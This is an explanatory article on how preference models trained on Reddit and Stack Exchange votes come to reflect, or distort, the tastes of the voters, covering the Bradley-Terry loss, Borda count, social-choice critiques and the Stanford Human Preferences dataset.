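# What a preference model inherits from the community whose ratings trained it

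## How votes and ratings become a preference model

A preference model is a computer model that scores a piece of output, such as an answer to a question, by how much people would like it compared with the alternatives. Developers train the model on many pairs of outputs, each with a label showing which output people preferred, and then use it to rank, filter or improve what other AI systems produce. Hired raters can supply the labels, but they are expensive, and websites where members vote on one another's writing or pictures have already collected millions of votes. When developers use those votes, the people who cast them are the model's source community. Whether the model ends up with their tastes depends on how votes become labels and how labels become scores.

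The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2023), which draws on the discussion site Reddit, includes a question from r/askculinary, a subreddit (a Reddit forum with its own topic, members and rules) for cooking questions. Somebody asked for the best way to take raspberries apart down to the individual seeds. They had ten pounds of raspberries and were using tweezers. One commenter suggested Pectinex, an enzyme, and guessed that a short soak might loosen the seeds. Another remarked that raspberry juice leaves a bright stain that soon fades. Readers can vote each comment up or down. Suppose the enzyme comment gets 30 upvotes and the stain comment 12, with no downvotes for either (these numbers are invented).

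A developer can use this as one training pair, with the question, the enzyme comment as the preferred answer, and the stain comment as the rejected one. The preference is a pooled label, a single verdict that combines many people's votes without recording how each person voted. It also omits the counts of 30 and 12, so it doesn't show that some readers disagreed. A count of 13 to 12 would have produced the same label.

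Losing the margin may matter less than one would expect. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained preference models on votes from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and compared results for pairs with different vote gaps. Models trained on gaps of one or two votes agreed with people's choices between chatbot answers 63.1% of the time, and models trained on gaps of eleven or more agreed 62.5% of the time. *WorldPM* concludes that the gap makes no difference. That is a little too strong, since on RewardBench, another test of preference models, models trained on the narrow gaps scored 79.9% and those trained on wider gaps scored 84% to 86%.

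### From a pair to a score

Developers usually start from a base model, a language model that has already learned to predict text. They replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number after the final word of the answer. At first these numbers mean nothing. Training adjusts the model until they agree with the labels as often as possible, and the link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. If the first answer has score a and the second has score b, then

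P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose the model gives the enzyme comment a score of 1.2 and the stain comment 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that people prefer the enzyme comment is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer that actually won:

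loss = −log P(winner preferred)

In the example the enzyme comment won, so the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If the voters had preferred the stain comment, the winner's predicted probability would have been only 0.31, and the loss would be 1.17. Each training step pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down in proportion to one minus the winner's probability, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. The model therefore learns less from pairs it already predicts correctly than from pairs it gets wrong.

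Only the difference between the two answers' scores enters the formula. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same question, the loss does not determine how an answer about raspberries should score against an answer about tax law.

### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a preference model is to rank answers. A chatbot writes several answers to one question, the preference model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This is called best-of-N sampling. In one test, Wang and colleagues had a chatbot write 256 answers to each question and kept the one with the top score.

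Developers can also use a preference model to filter training data. In rejection sampling, they generate answers, score them with the preference model and train the chatbot further on the good ones (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Keeping the best answer to each question relies on the kind of comparison the model learned to make, but applying a single cut-off to all questions assumes a common scale, which the scores lack.

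The most powerful use of a preference model is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely next time. Developers call a preference model used this way a reward model. They also add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and a chatbot that optimises it too far drifts away from what people wanted. In the algorithm Wang and colleagues used, the chatbot answers each question several times, and each answer's reward is its score minus the group's average, so again only comparisons between answers to the same question matter.

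*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, drops the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that this works because an answer's reward can be written in terms of how much more likely the trained chatbot is to give that answer than the original chatbot was. That quantity then replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula.

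Preference data is now one of several training signals. Lambert describes a newer stage of training in which the reward comes from checking the answer, as is possible in mathematics or code, and he sees preference training as mostly about style and wishes that are hard to quantify. Voters' tastes therefore matter most where answers can't be checked. They can also affect tasks unlike the ones voters rated. Wang and colleagues trained two reward models on the same in-house preference data, after first training one of them on Stack Exchange votes, and used each to train a chatbot. The chatbot whose reward model had been trained on the votes scored 78.1 on the team's creative-writing test, against 73.5 for the other. The team modelled the test on a benchmark judged by an AI, so the scores are weak evidence of what human readers would prefer, but they suggest that votes cast largely on programming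 and mathematics answers can change how a chatbot writes stories.

### Where the method came from

Researchers had tried for years to predict the popularity of Reddit posts before anyone used the votes to improve a chatbot. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, wanted to make chatbot replies less bland. They used Reddit data because the votes of many people seemed a better measure of how engaging a reply is than the opinion of any single annotator. Their system, DialogRPT, has separate models for predicting a comment's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), the number of direct replies it gets, and the length of the conversation that follows. For replies to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), the vote model scored "Me too!" at 0.17 and an offer of a free textbook at 0.61. The conversation-length model ranked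 a question about how the technology works above both.

Raw vote counts are misleading because a dull comment in a busy subreddit can outscore a good one in a quiet subreddit, and early comments have more time to collect votes. Gao and colleagues therefore compared only replies to the same comment or post, written within an hour of each other, whose scores differed by more than a set threshold. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes could be used only as the worse reply in a pair. They built 133 million pairs from 2011 and 2012 Reddit data, about 41 million of them from votes. Their loss is the Bradley-Terry loss in slightly different notation.

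A year later, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic used votes more broadly in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Good human comparisons of chatbot answers were scarce, so they trained the model on public data first and on those comparisons afterwards. They called the first stage preference model pretraining. It used 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism. The Reddit pairs came from subreddits that the researchers picked for quality, and the comment with more upvotes counted as the better one.

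One method scores each Stack Exchange answer by taking the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounding to a whole number, and adding one if the person who asked the question accepted the answer. Answers with a negative vote count score −1. The method then pairs answers whose scores differ and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred. An answer with 30 upvotes scores 5 and one with 12 scores 4, so the first is preferred. If the asker accepted the second, both score 5 and they can't be paired. One person's acceptance therefore counts for roughly as much as a doubling of the votes. Wang and colleagues, using the same sites, counted acceptance as one extra upvote, so the first answer would still be preferred, by 30 to 13. The two methods give different results from the same votes only because their developers chose to weight acceptance differently.

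Askell and colleagues also found that the model did better at later tasks when they replaced the site's exact ranking, "A beats B", with two cruder labels, "A is good" and "B is bad". The gain was about 5% when the model had 500 training pairs from the later task, and 2% when it had 5,000. They attribute the improvement to the model no longer having to unlearn one ranking before it can learn another. The source community's particular tastes can therefore be a problem for a developer who wants a general-purpose preference model.

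### Whose preferences the votes record

The phrase "the community's preferences" does not distinguish among all the members, the members who saw an item, those who voted on it, and those whose votes remained after the dataset was filtered. *VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of social norms in 13 subreddits, uses "community preference" to mean a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes. This shorthand is common and convenient, but the number comes only from the people who voted.

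Reddit publishes only vote totals, so outsiders can't easily see how far the voters differ from the membership as a whole. To get around this, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, asked Reddit users to install a browser extension that logged every click, page load and vote for a year. About half of the 309 people who agreed voted in less than 1% of their interactions with the site, so active raters are a minority even among people keen enough to volunteer for a study of Reddit.

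Posts also get uneven exposure. A participant was about four times as likely to interact with the post at the top of a list as with the tenth. Since votes largely decide the order of the list, early voters influence which posts later voters judge. People can also vote on posts from subreddits they have never joined, because Reddit's r/all page gathers posts from every subreddit.

Voters do not always read what they vote on. The participants voted on 41,540 posts, and for 73% of these they opened neither the content nor the comments before voting. Those posts appear in a list as headlines, whereas most of the datasets above consist of comments and answers, whose text is already on the page when the reader votes, so the 73% figure may not hold for them.

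The filters then remove votes for reasons that have little to do with anyone's opinion. Most Stack Exchange questions in Wang and colleagues' data had only one answer, which cannot form a pair, so the model learns nothing from votes on it. Gao and colleagues' one-hour rule excludes a good reply that arrives the next morning. Askell and colleagues left out r/AmItheAsshole, a subreddit where members judge one another's conduct, because it overlapped with one of their later tests. These decisions are sensible, but each changes whose votes the model learns from.

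### What it means for a model to reflect a community

Saying that a preference model reflects its source community may mean any of three things. The easiest to check is that the model predicts votes it has not seen. DialogRPT picked the comment with more net votes in 68.3% of test pairs. Guessing would give 50%, a score based on length gave 53.1%, and one based on individual words gave 57.1%, so the model had learned something about what Reddit users vote for. A model that predicts votes this well can still distort the community's preferences. Early in training, Wang and colleagues' model chose correctly in 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of those where the shorter one had. Stack Exchange voters do tend to prefer longer answers, but the model exaggerated this preference, and more data and larger models reduced the excess only gradually.

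Predicting test votes, however accurately, cannot establish that the model's scores match what all the community's members would say if asked. The test votes come from the same active raters and have passed through the same filters as the training votes. Establishing the match would require a survey that included members who never vote.

For chatbots, the most important claim about a preference model is that it judges new kinds of output as the community would. DialogRPT learned which human-written comments people preferred, but Gao and colleagues wanted it to choose between machine-written replies. They had five judges compare each of about 1,000 pairs of such replies. A combination of DialogRPT's vote and reply scores agreed with the judges 62.9% of the time. Agreement rose to 79.2% when the researchers added another model, trained to tell human replies from random or machine-written ones.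 DialogRPT's scores probably did worse alone because Reddit users seldom had to vote down the odd or irrelevant replies that a machine produces, so the votes contained little information about them.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with several source communities. They trained the same base model on 800,000 pairs from each site and compared its choices between two answers with those made by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. The model trained on Stack Exchange agreed with the visitors 62.8% of the time, the one trained on the question site Quora 60.2%, and the one trained on Reddit 55.1%, not far above chance. The visitors were not the Reddit users whose votes trained the model, just as Gao and colleagues' judges were crowd workers, so a low figure has two possible explanations. The model may predict Reddit users' preferences poorly when the answers are machine-written,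 or it may predict them well and the visitors may have different tastes. Distinguishing between them would require showing machine-written answers to the source community.

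## What a pooled score means when the voters disagree

A preference model gives each answer one score, whoever the reader is. That score can represent the voters' shared view if they agree about which answers are better. When they disagree, training still produces a single ranking, which may not match any voter's own.

Suppose the members of a forum compare three answers to a question: a joke, a plain answer and an answer full of citations. Sixty percent of them rank the joke first, the plain answer second and the citation-heavy answer last. The other 40% rank the plain answer first, the citation-heavy answer second and the joke last. Each vote compares two answers, every member votes equally often, and the developer collects the same number of votes on each pair.

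The joke wins both its contests by 60 to 40. The plain answer loses to the joke but takes every vote against the cited answer, since both groups prefer it. Averaged over two rivals, the joke wins 60% of the time, the plain answer 70% and the cited answer 20%. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes gives the plain answer a score of 0.31, the joke 0 and the cited answer −1.24. No member ranks the answers in that order, and the model is wrong about the majority on the pair that decides first place:

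| Pair | Voters who chose the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain over joke | 40% | 58% |
| Plain over cited | 100% | 82% |
| Joke over cited | 60% | 78% |

No set of scores could match all three percentages. If the plain answer beats the joke 40% of the time and the joke beats the cited answer 60% of the time, the formula implies that the plain and cited answers tie. But the plain answer always beats the cited one, so training raises the plain answer's score above the joke's. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives the same pattern with five people and three colours, where three of the five like blue best but red ranks first.

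A small lead can decide what users see. Best-of-N sampling from these three answers would always return the plain one, although 60% of members prefer the joke. In reinforcement learning, the effect depends on the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the ideal outcome, in which training multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(kr), where r is the answer's score and k grows as the penalty weakens. If the plain answer and the joke started out equally likely and k is 10, a lead of 0.31 makes the plain answer more than 20 times as likely as the joke.

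### Turnout, sampling and voting habits

If the minority votes three times as often as the majority, the 40% cast two thirds of the votes. The joke and the cited answer then each win a third of their comparisons, and the plain answer wins five sixths. The joke is still the favourite of 60% of the members, but it now ties for last place with the cited answer, which every member ranks below the plain one. When votes are anonymous, we can't tell from them whether a group is large or just votes often.

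If turnout is equal again but joke-against-plain pairs make up 80% of the data, with 10% for each of the other two pairs, the plain answer's unanimous win over the cited one has little weight in the fit. The fitted scores become 0 for the joke, −0.29 for the plain answer and −1.54 for the cited one, so the joke moves into first place. The switch happens once joke-against-plain pairs exceed half of the data. Such uneven sampling is common. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

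Near-copies can also change the ranking, even if the developer samples every pair equally. Suppose the thread contains several versions of the joke that members like equally, so each version beats another half the time. With three versions, the jokes and the plain answer tie at an average win rate of 55%, but with four, the jokes lead by 54% to 52%. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the developer still has to decide which answers count as close.

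So far each vote has been a separate training pair. A developer can instead reduce all the votes on a pair to one majority verdict, like the pooled labels described earlier. The joke then wins both its pairs, and the model ranks it first. This voting rule, called Copeland's, ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers in effect apply it by taking a majority vote before training.

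Upvotes on a forum work differently again, because readers approve of comments one at a time rather than choosing between two. If each of 100 members upvotes only their favourite, the joke gets 60 votes, the plain answer 40 and the cited answer none. If each upvotes their top two, the plain answer gets 100, the joke 60 and the cited answer 40. The members' tastes are the same in both cases, but which comment scores highest depends on how many each member upvotes.

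### Borda count

The outcome with evenly sampled pairs follows from a general result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters differ in ways the model can't see, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count. This is a voting rule that takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in eighteenth-century France. In the familiar version, each voter gives no points to the last-placed candidate, one to the next, and so on upwards. With 100 forum members, the plain answer gets 140 points, the joke 120 and the cited answer 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues define it through probabilities:

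BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

Here n is the number of answers, and P is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers a to b. This is the average win rate used above, apart from a rescaling that doesn't change the order.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that is free to give each answer any score. The proof starts from the fact that once training has minimised the loss, the upward pushes that an answer's score gets from its wins cancel the downward pushes from its losses. For every answer a, this means

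Σ_b predicted P(a beats b) = Σ_b actual P(a beats b)

The plain answer's predicted shares in the table add up to 0.58 + 0.82 = 1.40, and its actual shares add up to 0.40 + 1.00 = 1.40. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, and all the answers face the same field, so the answer with more actual wins must therefore have the higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and actual totals to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 article on tournament results.

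Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, or a passing lapse of judgment. They illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, using invented amounts, that mentioning the grant lowers the satisfaction of each of 80 well-off students by one unit and raises that of each of 20 poorer students by 20 units. Total satisfaction would rise by 320 units, but the students would vote 80 to 20 against mentioning the grant.

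Borda count misses the gain because it depends on where an answer stands in each rater's ranking, not how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think this is always a fault. Counting intensity would help the poorer students, but it could also give control to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

Borda count also gives voters a reason to lie. If the joke's supporters claim to prefer the cited answer to the plain one, the plain answer's average falls from 70% to 40%, the cited answer's rises to 50%, and the joke wins with 60%. Forum members could get a similar effect by downvoting a good comment that competes with their favourite.

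### Predicting a spread of scores

To study the effect of hidden context in real data, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public Anthropic dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. In half of the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. A model trained on the whole set isn't given the instruction behind each label. The researchers trained one model on each half and one on both, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt was paired with a safe answer and a harmful one, and the researchers counted how often each model scored the harmful answer higher.

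The model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer for 52.4% of the jailbreak prompts, and the one trained on harmlessness labels did so for 3.7%. But the harmlessness model was useless for judging helpfulness, agreeing with raters only 49.5% of the time. The combined model agreed with them 68.2% of the time but still preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of the jailbreak prompts. Harmful answers were often the more "helpful" ones, so in the pooled score their helpfulness could offset their harm.

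Their remedy, distributional preference learning, has the model predict a range of possible scores for each answer. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread pulls the prediction towards 50%, so the model can represent an answer that divides raters separately from one they all find mediocre. The other version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

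The spread of the scores did show that the data were mixed. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves, with the rest due to hidden context. In the mean-and-deviation version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, although the model had no information about the two sets of instructions.

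Detecting disagreement did not by itself make the ranking safer:

| Model trained on both kinds of label | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, ranked cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

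The cautious ranking judges each answer by the first percentile of its predicted scores, which is close to the lowest score any rater might give it. The best version roughly halved the rate of harmful choices, but scored two percentage points lower on helpfulness than the ordinary model. The researchers tested only how the models scored existing answers and did not use the models to train a chatbot.

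Caution makes sense when the disagreement is about harm. On the forum, it would rank the joke lower because members disagree about it most. Members of a forum devoted to humour might well want it ranked higher.

### Objections from voting theory

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use it to decide who gives feedback, what kind of feedback they give, and how to combine it. In the forum example, changing any of these changed the ranking.

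One way to judge a voting rule is to check it against axioms, which are requirements that any reasonable rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to preference models. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter ranks one answer above another, the combined ranking does too. For the forum, this means only that the plain answer must rank above the cited one. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule produces that ranking, which for the forum is joke, plain, cited. Borda count always satisfies Pareto optimality, but here it fails pairwise majority consistency.

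Real preference models can do worse than Borda count because they can't set each answer's score independently. They use the same internal weights to score every answer, including answers nobody has voted on. Ge and colleagues proved that when a model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, training it with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with a wide class of similar losses, can violate both axioms. The trained model can rank the cited answer above the plain one even when every voter prefers the plain one. This can happen because the weights that best fit most of the comparisons may reverse the order of a pair whose features differ in some other way.

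The proof constructs a case where this happens but does not show how often it happens in practice. Developers also usually train the whole network, not just the final weights, though Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the failure to richer models. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms by counting majority contests without overruling a unanimous choice. Less drastic repairs have followed. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can enforce both axioms, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates them less often than the standard method.

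Gölz and colleagues ask instead how much pooling can reduce users' satisfaction. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best average utility any chatbot could give its users and the average utility the trained chatbot gives them. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means users may get only half of what was possible. In their model, each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the user's own utilities (between 0 and 1) multiplied by a constant β. A user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time when β = 1 and 99% of the time when β = 5.

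When each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5. For an ordinary preference model, with no penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion is at most the square of this figure, or 1.17 and 6.4. More reliable choices make the problem worse because they carry less information about intensity. A user who nearly always picks the slightly better answer looks the same as one who cares about it a great deal.

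Gölz and colleagues show that, with the penalty, the distortion of standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can grow exponentially with β. In their example, almost all the comparisons involve an answer that the chatbot rarely gives. Getting those comparisons right leads the preference model to rank the two answers the chatbot does give in the wrong order.

They recommend an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which reaches the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. It drops the single score and trains a chatbot whose answers no rival could beat on average in head-to-head votes. On the forum, with no penalty, it would give the joke every time because the joke beats every other answer, so the 40% would always receive the answer they like least.

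### The defence of pooling

No member ranks the plain answer last, which is a good reason to rank it first. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over intense support from a narrower majority. They also note the common complaint that it rewards blandness. Members of a legal-advice forum might accept that, but members of a joke forum probably wouldn't.

Majority preferences don't always form a consistent ranking. If a third of the voters prefer A to B to C, another third prefer B to C to A, and the rest prefer C to A to B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Any single ranking must contradict at least one of these majorities.

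Haghtalab also co-wrote a partial rebuttal of the distortion results, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, with Oko, Ulichney and colleagues. They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme a reward can be, and in their subtitle they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", meaning that it does reasonably well by average satisfaction. They focus on the mismatch between the outputs in the training data and those the chatbot produced before RLHF. Gölz and colleagues had relied on such a mismatch to get exponential distortion, and they left open how RLHF performs without one. The defence of RLHF is therefore weakest for models that learn from votes on human-written comments and then score machine-written answers.

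### When pooling is harmless

If all the raters rank the answers the same way, it makes no difference how a developer combines their votes, provided the model can represent the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues identify another safe case. Suppose each rating equals the answer's average utility plus random variation that is independent across answers and has the same distribution for all of them. Under mild further conditions, ranking by Borda count is then the same as ranking by average utility. Careless clicks, changes of mood and honest mistakes about whether an enzyme loosens raspberry seeds may come close to this. The forum's disagreement about the joke does not, because it comes from two groups with opposite tastes and centres on one answer.

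Pooling within a group can be safe even when pooling everybody is not. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) study chatbots that are told which groups a user belongs to and can answer different groups differently. They prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 when nearly all its members share a favourite answer, as long as the chatbot is allowed to give that answer. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, they trained on one simulated comparison per person. Their method had an average distortion of 1.08 for the worst-served group, against 1.28 for Nash learning that ignored groups. Rating four coffees is very different from judging open-ended text, but the test measured satisfaction directly from ratings held back from training.

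The method requires data on each voter's groups, which public vote totals don't include. The totals may not even show that voters disagreed, since a net score of 12 can come from 12 upvotes and no downvotes, or from 112 upvotes and 100 downvotes.

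## Reddit votes on answers: the Stanford Human Preferences dataset

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), the source of the raspberry question, takes all its labels from net vote totals. It contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 question-and-answer subreddits. Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky built it for training reward models. A larger successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds votes from Stack Exchange.

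Each pair consists of a post and two comments that reply directly to it. A comment's score on Reddit is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes.

### How the timing rule picks a winner

Gao and colleagues used their one-hour rule to limit the head start that early comments get. SHP's creators instead kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score, and they labelled the later comment as preferred, because it had won with less time to collect votes. If the earlier comment had the higher score, they discarded the pair, since the lead could have come from the head start. (One numbered list in the documentation from Stanford has the order the wrong way round. The introduction and the definition of the field that stores the time gap both make the later comment the winner.)

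Suppose three people explain why a cake collapsed. The answer posted at 9:00 ends with a score of 40, the one from 9:30 with 25, and the one from 11:00 with 60. SHP would include two pairs from this thread, with the 11:00 answer preferred in both. It would leave out the pair of 9:00 and 9:30 answers, although readers may really have liked the 9:00 answer better.

The rule may also unintentionally teach a model to recognise late comments. The winner is always the later comment, so any trait more common in late comments than in early ones helps to identify winners. A late commenter may have spent longer writing, for instance, or may be correcting an earlier answer. A model that learned to recognise lateness would do well on SHP's test pairs, which were selected by the same rule, even if voters didn't care about lateness. Stanford reports no check for this.

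### Whose tastes the filters remove

SHP draws on subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where posts ask a question or give an instruction, members value comments for their helpfulness, and answers have some objective basis. These criteria favor subreddits like r/askscience over ones like r/AskAmericans, where answers come from personal experience. A model can therefore learn little from SHP about the tastes of small forums, or of those devoted to jokes, pictures or personal stories.

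Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts in a subreddit. The dataset starts with those and adds the 25 posts most similar to each, found with Reddit's search, for a total of up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. It excludes posts with a score below 10, which removes the tastes of members who spend their time on questions that few others read. Popular posts, which also attract visitors from outside the subreddit, have much more influence on the labels.

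SHP includes only comments with a score of at least 2, which removes much of the evidence about what members dislike. A developer could learn a good deal about a subreddit's norms from a comment at −15, for example. Downvotes affect the labels only by lowering the scores of comments that still end up at 2 or more.

The dataset also excludes comments by moderators, by the person who wrote the post, and by users who had since deleted their accounts. This doesn't remove their votes. Moderators also still influence the data by deleting comments, because voters can't upvote an answer that has been removed. On r/askhistorians, a heavily moderated subreddit where members expect citations, voters choose among the answers that moderators have allowed.

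The person who asked the question often knows best whether the advice worked, but SHP, unlike the Stack Exchange data, gives that person's opinion no extra weight. SHP also excludes every post that its author edited, so if an asker edited the post to add a missing detail or report which suggestion had worked, the whole thread was left out.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset excludes posts that only linked to another page, posts marked as adult, and anything from 2023 or later. It uses at most 50 comments from each post, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of comments. Fifty comments can form 1,225 pairs, though the timing rule and the other filters leave far fewer.

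The voters also had information that the model lacks. They could open a link in a comment and check the source, but the dataset usually keeps the linked words without the address. The raspberry question referred to a picture, which a text-only model can't see.

### What the SteamSHP models learned

The same researchers trained two preference models, called SteamSHP, on SHP and on the helpfulness half of the Anthropic comparisons that Siththaranjan and colleagues used. Both models start from FLAN-T5, a family of language models from Google. The larger one, with 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), picked the preferred answer in 72.8% of test pairs, and the smaller one, with 780 million, did so in 72.0%.

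These models take the question and both answers together and output the letter A or B, rather than scoring each answer separately as described earlier. A developer who wants a score for one answer can put it in position A, leave B empty, and use the probability that the model gives to A. Choosing between answers by comparing these scores lowers accuracy by only about half a percentage point, according to *SteamSHP-Large*, Stanford NLP's documentation for the smaller model.

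One of its examples concerns a person whose grocery order arrived with 50 pounds of limes instead of five. One answer was to freeze the juice and zest in small quantities, and the other was "Lime marmalade lol". SteamSHP-Large's task was to predict which answer people had preferred, and it chose the marmalade, which readers may or may not find more helpful.

The researchers used only 125,000 of the 392,000 training examples. From SHP they took pairs in which the winner's score was at least twice the loser's, with no more than five pairs per post, and found that this worked better than using everything. Wang and colleagues found that the vote gap made little difference on most of their tests, but they looked at the difference between scores rather than the ratio. Scores of 4 and 2 have a ratio of 2 but differ by only two votes, while scores of 400 and 300 differ by 100 votes but have a ratio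 of only 1.33. The two teams also used different sites, models and tests, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

SteamSHP-Large did much better on some subreddits than on others:

| Subreddit | Pairs in SHP | SteamSHP-Large accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| r/askengineers | 62,888 | 71.5% |
| r/askculinary | 50,367 | 72.0% |
| r/askbaking | 47,647 | 66.6% |
| r/changemyview | 41,646 | 69.8% |
| r/askacademia | 35,253 | 74.4% |
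| r/asksciencefiction | 32,945 | 72.7% |
| r/legaladvice | 23,287 | 79.6% |
| r/explainlikeimfive | 21,676 | 73.1% |
| r/askscience | 15,192 | 69.3% |
| r/askphilosophy | 11,592 | 68.4% |
| r/askhr | 9,331 | 75.1% |
| r/askphysics | 8,360 | 78.9% |
| r/askdocs | 7,219 | 69.2% |
| r/askanthropology | 4,381 | 79.3% |
| r/askvet | 3,694 | 77.0% |
| r/askhistorians | 3,541 | 74.8% |
| r/askcarguys | 3,503 | 73.0% |
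| r/asksocialscience | 3,041 | 82.3% |

The top four subreddits supply about 53% of the pairs, and the two cooking forums supply a quarter. r/asksciencefiction, where members answer questions about fictional worlds, supplies more than twice as many pairs as r/askscience. A model trained on all of SHP without adjusting these shares learns far more from bakers than from social scientists. The limit of five pairs per post probably evened out the shares somewhat for SteamSHP.

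More data did not make a subreddit easier to predict. r/askbaking has the third-most pairs and the lowest accuracy, while r/asksocialscience has the fewest pairs and the highest accuracy. The r/asksocialscience accuracy comes from at most 188 test pairs, so it could easily be off by five points in either direction, but the difference between the two subreddits is larger than that.

Bakers may disagree more about what makes a good answer, or their reasons may be harder to detect in the text. The votes on r/asksocialscience may also be more lopsided. Stanford notes that strong preferences are easier to predict than weak ones and recommends reporting accuracy separately for different score ratios. Without those figures for each subreddit, we can't tell from the table which communities have the most consistent tastes.

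### Is there one Reddit taste?

Stanford also expects a single FLAN-T5 model of the larger size, trained on all of SHP's training data, to reach 72% to 73% accuracy overall and 65% to 80% on individual subreddits. Even the lowest figure is well above chance, which might suggest that Reddit users share a taste and that the model has learned it.

The model could get the same results by learning many different tastes. Its input includes the question, which usually makes the subject obvious, so the model can apply one standard to answers about sourdough and another to answers about a landlord's deposit. Some later models also get the subreddit's name, which makes the distinction explicit.

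A better test is to train a model on one subreddit and try it on another. Stanford warns that accuracy will be poor if the two are unrelated, as when a model is trained on r/askculinary and tested on r/askcarguys, but doesn't say how poor. So any general Reddit taste is too weak for a model trained on votes about cooking to predict votes about cars well.

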